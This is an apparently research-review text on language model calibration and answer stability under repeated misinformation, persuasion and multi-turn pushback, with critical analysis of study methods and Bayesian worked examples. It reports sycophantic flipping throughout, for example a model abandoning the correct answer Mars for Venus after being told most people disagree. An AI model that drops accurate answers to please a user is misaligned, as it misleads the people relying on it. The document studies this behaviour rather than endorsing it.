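*Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation* (2024) provides the most direct evidence that repetition can make a model more certain of a falsehood. Fastowski and Kasneci inserted false information into factual questions and measured the model's uncertainty about its answers. When the insertion led to a wrong answer, uncertainty rose by as much as 56.6 per cent, which is desirable. But inserting the same falsehood several times could lower the model's uncertainty about its wrong answer to 52.8 per cent below its level on the question without the false information.

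This didn't happen to every model. Repeating the false claim made GPT-3.5 more uncertain, while Mistral and LLaMA models could switch from the right answer to the wrong one. One plausible cause of the drop is the copying effect that also inflates sequence likelihood in long conversations.

Fastowski and Kasneci report uncertainty, not calibration error, but lower uncertainty on wrong answers produces overconfidence. Counting flipped answers would not detect this drop in uncertainty, because the answer is equally wrong after one insertion of the false claim and after ten.

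### The illusory truth effect

People also rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before. Psychologists first reported this *illusory truth effect* in 1977. Students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, and gave higher ratings to the repeated statements, whether true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

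*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether repeating a statement led text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn, to rate it as more true. The statements were neither obviously true nor obviously false, such as that orchids grow wild on every continent. The model rated repeated statements as more true, while its ratings of how interesting, important or positive they were did not change significantly.

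Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated the test with four small models. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one statement present in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. This is how much higher the repeated statements scored for truth:

| Model | Difference in truth rating |
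|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 |
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) |

Gemma's rating for truth rose more than its other ratings, as expected from the illusory truth effect. Qwen's rating for importance rose even more than its rating for truth, so Bouleimen and colleagues attributed Qwen's result to familiarity in general.

The average difference hides something that matters more for telling true from false. Bouleimen and colleagues model the rating r′ of a repeated statement from its rating r when new:

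$$r' = r + \text{offset} + (r - 4)\times\text{tilt}$$

For Gemma at its more random setting, the offset is 0.868 and the tilt is −0.365. A statement it would rate 2 when new gets 3.6 after repetition, while one it would rate 6 gets 6.1. Repetition therefore raises ratings most for the least believable claims, and the gap between the two statements shrinks from 4 points to about 2.5. If a model's confidence in claims behaved the same way, repetition would make that confidence too high for false claims and less useful for telling them from true ones.

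That remains a guess, since Bouleimen and colleagues compare ratings with each other and not with the truth of the statements. They also compare five exposures only with none, so they can't show whether the second to fifth exposures added anything to the effect of the first. The flip counts above suggest that a single exposure may produce much of the effect. The model also only saw the claim in its feed, and nobody argued with it.

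### Training models to hold their ground

A prompt that warns the model about malicious users reduced ChatGPT's misinformed rate in the study by Xu and colleagues, who expected training to do better. Huang and colleagues tried both. For *adversarial fine-tuning*, which means further training on a model's own failures, they took 500 cases per model in which persuasion had worked, trained on 400 and tested on the other 100. The training replies state the correct answer, name the tactic, dismiss the argument as rhetoric and keep to the answer. The alternative was a prompt telling the model to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments. These robustness scores average all the question sets and tactics:

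| Model | No defence | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning barely helped either Llama model, and the prompt worked better on both. The comparison between models is not quite fair, because GPT-4o-mini went through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, while the other five were trained with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. For the three models where fine-tuning clearly worked, the prompt alone achieved most of the gain.

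In every training example the person arguing is wrong, so a model could score well by learning to reject all arguments. One example asks whether the Golden State Warriors are from San Francisco. The person arguing against this cites the team's move from Philadelphia in 1962 and its name change in 1971, both of which are true. The training reply insists on "yes" and calls the argument a rhetorical technique, not factual evidence.

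Huang and colleagues checked that the fine-tuned models still answered most questions correctly before any persuasion, but not whether they would still accept a correction. A model that learned to reject every argument would keep whatever calibration it had at the first turn, but would stay just as confident in its mistakes after a user pointed them out. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests both misleading and corrective persuasion for this reason.

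## Repeated questions without an opponent

When a user asks a model to elaborate several times, the conversation fills up with the model's own statements. That alone may disturb calibration, even though the user isn't trying to change the model's answer. When Tran politely asked Qwen2.5 7B for its answer again, the model's sequence likelihood rose by 14 points while its accuracy hardly changed.

### Four requests to elaborate

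Harshavardhan looked for a similar effect in the confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 state about their answers. In the first of three conditions, the model answers a question once. In the second, it answers and then gets four neutral follow-ups in the same conversation, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" In the third, it gets the same question in five fresh conversations.

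Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions, but cost limited the follow-up condition to 15 per model, five of each type. This is how much stated confidence changed between the first and fifth turns, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Factual | Technical | Open-ended | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.094 | −0.032 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.001 |
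| GPT-5.2 | 0.000 | −0.004 | +0.026 | +0.007 |

Harshavardhan had predicted a rise in confidence. Only Claude's change is statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it wouldn't be after a standard correction for testing three models. Claude's drop came almost entirely from the five open-ended questions, on which its confidence fell from about 87 to 78 per cent. On the factual questions, all three models started at 98 to 100 per cent, so their confidence had almost no room to rise.

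It is also unclear how the study obtained these figures. According to the paper, they come from a follow-up that asks what the model is most and least confident about. Each conversation contains that follow-up only once, but measuring a change between two turns requires two readings.

Even if the figures are right, they can't show whether Claude's calibration got better or worse. The open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so the lower confidence can't be compared with accuracy.

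### Fresh conversations that seem to improve

The paper's most striking claim is about the ECE. Harshavardhan argues that calibration naturally improves when a model meets a question again, and that follow-ups prevent this improvement. These are the figures behind the claim:

| Model and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, follow-ups | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
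| Claude, fresh conversations | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini, follow-ups | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini, fresh conversations | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, follow-ups | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.2, fresh conversations | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

The first of the five repeats has the highest ECE for all three models. Each repeat is a fresh conversation, and the model has no memory of earlier ones, so every repeat should be equally likely to have the highest ECE. The chance of the first repeat ranking highest for all three models would then be 1 in 125. Something in the procedure probably differed between the first repeat and the rest.

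Scoring probably explains Gemini's figures. Its confidence rose by only 0.002 between the first and fifth fresh conversations, so the accuracy that the study recorded must have changed. If Gemini's confidence was 0.994 throughout, the ECE would be 0.327 with ten of 15 answers marked right and 0.006 with all 15 marked right. The difference is five answers, the same as the number of open-ended questions. The study most likely marked the open-ended answers wrong in the first repeat, then marked them right or left them out. This is an inference from the totals, because the paper doesn't show how it marked individual answers.

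The follow-up condition has a similar problem. Harshavardhan describes Gemini's ECE there as flat at about 0.333, but it is near that value only on turns 1, 3 and 5. The five figures are almost exactly what 5, 3, 5, 1 and 5 wrong answers out of 15 would produce at a constant confidence of 0.999. ECE for Claude and GPT-5.2 also alternates, high on odd turns and low on even ones. Models from three companies are unlikely to share this pattern unless the procedure causes it. The study may have marked elaborations as though they were answers. GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.629 at turn 5 requires at least nine wrong marks out of 15, so some factual or technical replies must have been marked wrong too. A model explaining its reasoning may not repeat the answer, and a program looking for that answer would then mark the reply wrong.

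The significance tests on the ECE don't settle the matter because their reported figures are inconsistent. For Claude, the paper reports an F statistic of 22.77 and an effect size of 0.791, which together imply 24 residual degrees of freedom and therefore seven questions. But the paper reports 56 residual degrees of freedom, which implies 15 questions. The results for the other two models have the same discrepancy.

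Independent repeats are still worth including because they can expose errors of this kind. If the ECE depends on the order of unconnected conversations, the researcher needs to fix the scoring before comparing conditions. Gemini's ECE ranges from 0.005 to 0.327 in fresh conversations and from 0.066 to 0.333 in follow-up turns, so we can't tell from this study whether follow-ups affected its calibration, even before accounting for the ECE's upward bias in small samples.

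### When each turn adds a clue

A user may also repeat a question while supplying more information, in which case confidence should change. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* tests this with guessing games and quiz questions. In one game the model has to identify the city of Bogor, Indonesia. It learns that the city is in Asia, then that it is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and guesses after each clue. Language models generated the clues for the guessing games, and the quiz clues came from two existing question sets. The clues stayed fixed during the test, so all four models saw the same ones.

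The researchers set two requirements. Confidence should match accuracy at every stage of the conversation, and it should rise as clues accumulate. Since conversations differ in length, they define the stage of turn i in a conversation of L turns as i/L and sort all turns into B groups by stage. The first measure is the average gap between accuracy and confidence in these groups:

$$\mathrm{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

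Unlike the ordinary ECE, this formula groups answers by stage instead of by confidence, so overconfident and underconfident answers at the same stage cancel out.

The second measure is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a conversation. It is the number of pairs in which confidence rose minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs. Confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 give six pairs. Confidence rises in five and falls in one, so τ is 0.67.

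Here are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on the city game, where its guesses were right 18.6 per cent of the time. Both measures are multiplied by 100:

| Confidence measure | InfoECE | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 65.5 | 16.9 |
| Verbal confidence after reasoning | 70.2 | 18.2 |
| Agreement across samples | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| P(True) | 80.0 | 3.3 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 81.5 |

P(Sufficient) is the researchers' own method. They ask the model whether the clues establish that its guess is the only possible answer, and use the probability of "yes" as the confidence. This suits a game in which many cities still fit the early clues and most early guesses are wrong. It differs somewhat from the probability that the guess is right, though. If two equally likely cities remain, the clues are insufficient, but a guess will be right half the time.

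The 5.3 is also the method's best result. Across the other 15 combinations of model and question set, its InfoECE ranges from 11.5 to 45.9. (An appendix appears to swap the two Llama models, but the average confidences reported elsewhere in the paper fit the figures above.)

Confidence can meet one requirement and fail the other. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned before stating its confidence in the city game, its confidence rose with the clues (τ of 79.0) but was far too high throughout (InfoECE of 64.6).

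### Clues that contain no information

Rising confidence could reflect the length of the conversation instead of the clues. To check, the researchers replaced a real clue with an empty one, such as the fact that the city contains buildings. This is close to repetition without an opponent, since the conversation grows but the evidence doesn't. These are the changes in confidence after an empty clue and after a real one in the city game, in percentage points:

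| Model | Verbal: empty | Verbal: real | P(True): empty | P(True): real | P(Sufficient): empty | P(Sufficient): real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.7 | −0.2 | +11.8 | +9.7 | +1.7 | +9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +2.4 | +12.5 | 0.0 | +7.0 | −11.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.1 | −9.3 | −3.8 | +10.3 | −21.3 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −3.3 | +6.4 | +14.6 | +29.3 | −11.8 | −13.0 |

(The last figure is doubtful, because P(Sufficient) otherwise rose steadily with the clues for that model.)

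Verbal confidence barely changed after an empty clue, consistent with the small changes in Harshavardhan's study. P(True) rose sharply in two models, and in Llama 3.1 8B it rose more after an empty clue than after a real one.

The researchers count the falls in P(Sufficient) as a strength of the method because it penalises uninformative turns. But a measure that tracked the evidence would not have changed after an empty clue. For Llama 3.1 70B, an empty clue lowered P(Sufficient) almost as much as a real clue raised it. The test also covers only one empty clue at a time, so it can't show whether these changes add up over several turns.

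P(Sufficient) also depends on how the clues are presented. In a version of twenty questions, Llama 3.1 70B was right 33.9 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 34.8 per cent. Given the same clues as a short summary, it was right 32.3 per cent of the time, but its average confidence dropped to 15.3 per cent.

### The martingale test

In a conversation without new clues, all that a model gains from turn to turn is its own earlier answers. These tell it nothing about the world, so its probabilities shouldn't move in a direction that anyone could predict. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, test this using a condition from probability theory called the martingale property. Let θ_n be the model's probabilities for its next answer after it has given answers A_1 to A_n. The property requires, for every n and k,

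$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1,\dots,A_n] = \theta_n$$

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70 per cent and option B 30 per cent. If it writes A, its probability for A rises to 79 per cent, and if it writes B, that probability falls to 49. The average is 0.7 × 79 + 0.3 × 49 = 70, the starting probability, so the property holds. If the two figures were 90 and 60, the average would be 81, and the model's probability for A would rise on average merely because it answered again.

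Confidence in the best guess can still rise as clues come in. Suppose two cities are equally likely and the next clue will settle which is correct. Each city's probability will go to either 0 or 100 per cent, with an average of 50, but confidence in the best guess will rise from 50 to 100 per cent whichever city it is.

Kim and colleagues told models to write a list of answers to one multiple-choice question, drawing each answer from their own probabilities and ignoring the earlier ones. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would keep the same probabilities for every answer. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, since upward and downward shifts after different answers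 can cancel out.

Most of the drift disappeared when the list began with five seed answers from independent repeats of the question. Seeding had a less consistent effect on Llama's calibration. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Question set | One ordinary answer | List without seeds | List with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2%, 0.246 | 46.0%, 0.176 | 61.2%, 0.128 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5%, 0.125 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 80.7%, 0.126 |
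| CommonsenseQA | 78.0%, 0.107 | 50.0%, 0.127 | 78.0%, 0.197 |

The seeds restored the accuracy lost with the list format. They lowered the ECE on two question sets and raised it on CommonsenseQA. With at most 200 questions in each set, small differences in ECE mean little, but Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift doesn't ensure calibration. For example, a model that assigned 99 per cent probability to the same wrong option on every line would satisfy the martingale property.

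They also fine-tuned Llama to make its early probabilities match its later ones. With five seeds, this lowered the ECE to 0.157, 0.085 and 0.067 on the three sets, below the ECE for ordinary answers each time. The training never uses the correct answers, so it cannot detect when a stable belief is false.

Models that work from their own output over longer periods may be less well calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examined three common methods of iterative self-improvement and found that overconfidence grew over successive rounds, resulting in a large ECE. Recalibrating the model after the last round removed much of that error.

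## Eight challenges in a row to reasoning models

Most of the models in the persuasion experiments so far were small or dated from 2024 or earlier. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, might resist persuasion better because they can return to their derivation when a user disagrees. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attack*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 700 four-option questions in 39 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law.

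Whenever a model's first answer was right, the user sent eight different challenges in random order in the same conversation. The user asked "Are you sure?", disagreed flatly, suggested a particular wrong answer, complained of feeling misled, insulted the model, claimed to be an expert, said that most people disagree, and pretended to agree while naming a wrong answer. The conversations continued after a model changed its answer, so the results for later challenges aren't limited to answers that survived the earlier ones. But the results leave out every question that the model first got wrong, and there was no neutral follow-up.

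### Right answers lost and regained

The accuracies below are percentages of the answers that were right at first. The share that never flipped is calculated from the paper's counts of flip patterns.

| Model | Right at first, of 700 | Never flipped | Round 1 | Worst round | Round 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 95% | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 94% | 97.4 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
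| Grok-3 | 597 | 93% | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 87% | 97.7 | 93.9 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 86% | 99.2 | 91.5 | 98.3 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 84% | 96.9 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 80% | 96.5 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 60% | 98.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 48% | 95.2 | 78.3 | 85.8 | 86.3 |

Claude 4.5 (the paper doesn't specify which size) answered the most questions correctly and abandoned the most correct answers when challenged. The questions it answered correctly probably included harder ones, since it got 86 more right than GPT-5.1 did, but that can't explain the difference. Even if Claude had flipped on all 86 extra questions, it would still have flipped on 261 of the other 578, compared with 33 for GPT-5.1.

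Models that gave up a right answer usually returned to it. Claude gave up a right answer in 347 conversations but was right again by round 8 in 253 of them. Across the nine models, in just over half of the 1,108 conversations with a flip, the model stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then recovered. Claude changed back and forth three or more times in 94 conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59.

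GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning, averaged 91.5 per cent on the same basis. Seven of the nine reasoning models did better, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well and Claude did significantly worse. Li and colleagues also suggest that some models used the extra rounds to recover from errors, because their accuracy under challenge was higher than their initial accuracy. But the two figures cover different sets of questions. GPT-5.1's initial 82.6 per cent is a share of all 700 questions, while its 98.9 per cent under challenge is a share of the 578 it had already got right.

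Six of the nine reasoning models ended the eight rounds within about a percentage point of their round 1 accuracy or above it, so the effect of pressure didn't build up steadily. In the three small models studied in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, by contrast, several rounds of pressure had more effect than one. Grok-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.3 per cent in round 5 to 91.5 in round 6, and was back at 98.3 by round 8. The eight messages probably came in the same order for all of a model's questions, so the dip may reflect one effective message. If each question had its own random order, every round would contain a mixture of all eight messages, and such a sharp dip would be hard to explain.

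### Which challenges worked

Li and colleagues report that suggesting a particular wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest flip rate in every model. The claim of expertise had the least effect overall. Claude was especially susceptible to the claim that most people disagree. In one published example, it correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus after that claim. The GPT models mostly resisted that message but were more susceptible to insults and emotional appeals.

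A second set of counts in the paper gives a less clear picture. It assigns each of the 1,108 conversations with a flip to a group of messages:

| Kind of challenge | Messages in the group | Conversations | Per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" and flat disagreement | 2 | 338 | 169 |
| Suggesting a wrong answer | 1 | 155 | 155 |
| Emotional appeal and insult | 2 | 278 | 139 |
| Expertise, majority and false agreement | 3 | 337 | 112 |

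Per message, the suggestion did only slightly better than average. It accounts for 44 of Grok-4.1's 92 conversations but only two of Grok-3's 39. These counts are hard to reconcile with a top-two rank in every model.

The paper also diagnoses "reasoning fatigue", and cites as confirmation that Claude had 94 cases of fatigue and 94 cases of repeated switching. But the two counts are identical for each of the nine models. Since repeated switching is one of the signs used to identify fatigue, the match doesn't show that reasoning deteriorated.

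### Confidence on a compressed scale

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' confidence predicted which answers were right. They told the models to end their replies with "The correct answer: X" and computed the sequence likelihood of those five tokens alone.

The scores had a mean of 96.1 per cent and a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and none was below 78. The paper attributes this narrow range to overconfidence caused by long reasoning, but the formula would also produce it. Four of the five tokens are a fixed phrase that the model has been told to write, so their probabilities should be close to 1. If the chosen letter has probability p, the geometric mean is then roughly

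$$c \approx p^{1/5}$$

A letter with a probability of 0.50 scores 0.87, and one with a probability of 0.29 scores 0.78, the lowest score in the data. The mean score corresponds to a letter probability of about 0.82. GPT-4o had similarly high scores in an earlier study that used the same formula, so high scores don't require long reasoning.

Taking a fifth root compresses the scores but doesn't change their order, so the compression doesn't explain why they failed to rank the answers. The AUROC, which depends only on order, was 0.54, barely better than chance. One possible reason for the poor ranking is that the reasoning usually arrives at a letter before the final phrase begins, so the probability of that letter mostly measures how likely the model is to copy it.

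The other statistic is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable can only be 0 or 1:

$$r = \frac{\bar c_1 - \bar c_0}{s}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here c̄₁ and c̄₀ are the mean confidences of right and wrong answers, s is the standard deviation of all confidences, and q is the share of right answers. The result was −0.08 (p = 0.054). If 90 per cent of the answers were right, right answers would have averaged about 1.2 points less confidence than wrong ones.

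The two results point in opposite directions, since an AUROC above 0.5 means right answers tended to have higher confidence. Both can be true if the scores are skewed, but one of the calculations may have used flips instead of correct answers. The relationship is very weak in either case.

Neither statistic measures calibration, and the paper reports no ECE. Whether a mean confidence of 96.1 per cent is too high depends on which answers it covers. If it covers the initial answers to all 700 questions, it would be too high for any of the nine models, which got between 82 and 95 per cent right. If it covers answers under challenge to questions the model initially got right, it would be about right or slightly low for most models, which were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't name the model behind these scores, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy can't be calculated.

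### Writing confidence into the conversation

These measurements were meant to explain why a defence called *confidence-aware response generation* (CARG) had stopped working. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARG, which needs no training. After each answer, a program computes the five-token confidence score and adds it to the conversation history. The model reads its earlier answers with their scores when it replies to the next challenge. The aim is for it to keep answers with high scores and reconsider the others.

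When GPT-4o faced the same eight kinds of challenge, CARG raised its average accuracy over eight rounds from 71.3 to 74.8 per cent of all 700 questions, or about 24 more correct answers per round. Accuracy also varied less from round to round.

It is less clear that the content of the scores was responsible. *Firm or Fickle?* justifies the method by saying that GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy rose and fell together. Its average confidence was between 0.97 and 0.99 in seven of the eight rounds (the other figure, 0.80, looks like a misprint), and across those seven the correlation with accuracy is only about 0.4. Even a perfect correlation between round averages wouldn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a round. A model that reads after every answer that it was 98 per cent sure may just become more reluctant to change its answer, which would raise accuracy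 in this study because only right answers were challenged.

The later paper includes a control that can test this, in which the program writes random numbers into the history instead of real scores:

| What the program adds to the history | Average accuracy under challenge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% |
| Confidence computed over the whole reply | 98.4% |
| Confidence computed over the final phrase | 98.3% |
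| Random numbers | 98.9% |

Li and colleagues explain the success of the random numbers partly by comparing them to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The comparison is loose, because CARG involves no training. The researchers also argue that real confidence scores protect the answers that need it least. Correct answers with low confidence flipped 8.8 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as those with high confidence, yet CARG gives the model less reason to keep them. This would be sensible for a calibrated model, because its low-confidence answers are more often wrong and should be easier to change.

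Chance is a simpler explanation. The paper gives no significance test, and with about 580 questions a gain of 0.4 points is two or three answers per round. If answers in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a difference between two separate runs is about half a point. The model also had little room to improve, since it was already right 98.5 per cent of the time without help.

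If the effect is real, the size of the numbers may matter more than their randomness. According to the main text, they ranged from 0.5 to 1, which would put their average near 0.75, well below the real scores. (An appendix gives the range as 0 to 1.) Adding the same number after every answer, 0.75 in one run and 0.96 in another, would test this. The real scores had no measurable benefit in this experiment.

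### A steady answer can be wrong

A model can keep its answers under pressure and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and never changes an answer. If it reports 99 per cent confidence every time, it is 9 points overconfident before and after any argument. A model that often changes its answers under pressure can still be well calibrated if its confidence falls to match its accuracy.

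Steadiness can be mistaken for knowledge. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's first answers. After the user asked the model to answer again, the probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model had got wrong and continued to get wrong. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, so it seemed to track whichever answer the model would keep. This pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5 7B but not for four of the other five models.

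Wrong answers can be very persistent. Tran took 81 wrong answers that Qwen had kept after one request to answer again, and repeated the request until turn 5. Qwen corrected only two of them. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the wording. The nine reasoning models may be as steady when they are wrong as when they are right, but we can't tell from a test that challenges only right answers.

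### Pushback on newer models

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, challenged wrong answers as well as right ones. They gave ten models 897 clinical cases to diagnose and 1,000 PubMedQA questions, this time with "maybe" allowed as well as yes and no. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote four increasingly forceful objections for each conversation and judged whether the model had changed its answer. This is the share of first answers that survived all four:

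| Model | Diagnoses | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 14.3% |

Li and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept 84 per cent of its right answers through eight fixed challenges. It kept a much smaller share on PubMedQA, which shows how much steadiness depends on the questions and the persuader. The PubMedQA objections were written for each conversation and may have been more persuasive, and the model could easily switch to "maybe".

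On PubMedQA, GPT-5 gave up 88.4 per cent of its right answers and 68.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Kim, Luo and colleagues describe this kind of asymmetry as miscalibrated confidence, but they didn't measure confidence. The asymmetry may come partly from the answer format, because models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

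The most recent results come from Huang and Zhang, whose eleven models include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Besides the arithmetic problems described earlier, they used 240 short moral dilemmas with a single line of pushback. For ten of the models (Astra was added too late for this analysis), resistance to one kind of pushback barely predicted resistance to another. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control, but a mild challenge without an opinion added only 4.0 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Neither kind of pushback had much effect on Claude Opus 5.

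Huang and Zhang also found that agreement among a model's repeated verdicts was a good predictor of flips. They asked each model for its verdict on each dilemma 21 times before applying any pressure. On the ten dilemmas where Sonnet 5 was most divided, the opposing opinion raised its flip rate by 91.7 points, compared with 17.5 points where all 21 verdicts had agreed. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the result can't show whether agreement was calibrated. Nine of the eleven models also ran with little or no reasoning, which makes the results hard to compare with those of the nine reasoning models.

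Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. The press account *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that the company's testers found Opus 4.7 prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", although its overall scores were similar to those of earlier models. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate, the frequency of made-up claims, fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. These developer results also do not compare confidence with accuracy while a user is arguing. There appears to be no published measurement of calibration under pressure for any frontier model released in 2026.

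## How far a calibrated model should move when pushed

People who know something about a subject dispute wrong answers more often than right ones, so an objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong. A model that ignores such evidence is miscalibrated, even though persuasion tests usually count keeping the original answer as a success.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

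$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in an answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a critic objects to 60 per cent of wrong answers and 30 per cent of right ones. An objection is then half as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is one half. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 2 to 1. The model should keep its answer, which is still more likely to be right than wrong, but lower its reported confidence to about 67 per cent.

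Over 1,000 such answers, the same critic produces this pattern:

| Critic's reaction | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 240 | 120 | 67% |
| Says nothing | 560 | 80 | 87.5% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |

A model that stays at 80 per cent confidence throughout is calibrated over all 1,000 answers, but it is 13 points overconfident in the answers that the critic disputed and 7.5 points underconfident in the rest. The correct confidence levels for the two groups, weighted by group size, average 80 per cent, as the martingale test requires.

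Suppose the critic now repeats the objection word for word. If they always repeat themselves, the repetition is just as likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so confidence should stay at 67 per cent. If they drop a fifth of their mistaken objections but only a tenth of their sound ones, confidence should fall to 64 per cent. A model that treated every repetition as a new objection would fall to 50 per cent the second time the critic objected and 11 per cent the fifth time. If a second critic with the same record reached the same view independently, confidence should fall to 50 per cent.

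How far a model should move depends on how reliable the critic is. The program that Zhang and colleagues used objects to every answer, so its objections carry no information about whether an answer is right. Anyone who knew this would ignore them, but a model chatting with the program doesn't know it. To judge whether a model moved too far, a study needs to establish both the critic's reliability and what the model could know about it.

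### Advice with a stated accuracy

In their experiment with city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues had a fictitious adviser model agree with Gemma 3 12B's first answer, disagree with it or give no advice. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50 per cent (chance on these questions) to 100 per cent. Half of the conditions hid Gemma's first answer from it, but the researchers had already recorded its confidence in that answer.

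An adviser with accuracy q opposes a right answer with probability 1 − q and a wrong one with probability q, which makes the likelihood ratio (1 − q)/q. If Gemma is 80 per cent confident and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 per cent. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma gave way much more easily than that:

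| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which Gemma should switch | Confidence below which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In effect, Gemma gave a coin toss the weight due to an adviser who is right 77 per cent of the time.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how confident an ideal Bayesian observer would be in the first answer after hearing the advice, then subtracted that from Gemma's actual confidence. These are the average differences in percentage points:

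| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

The condition in the right-hand column resembles an ordinary chat, because the model's earlier replies stay in view. In that condition, Gemma remained too confident in its first answer even after the adviser disagreed, so on balance it underreacted. When its first answer was hidden, the same advice made it overreact by 30 points.

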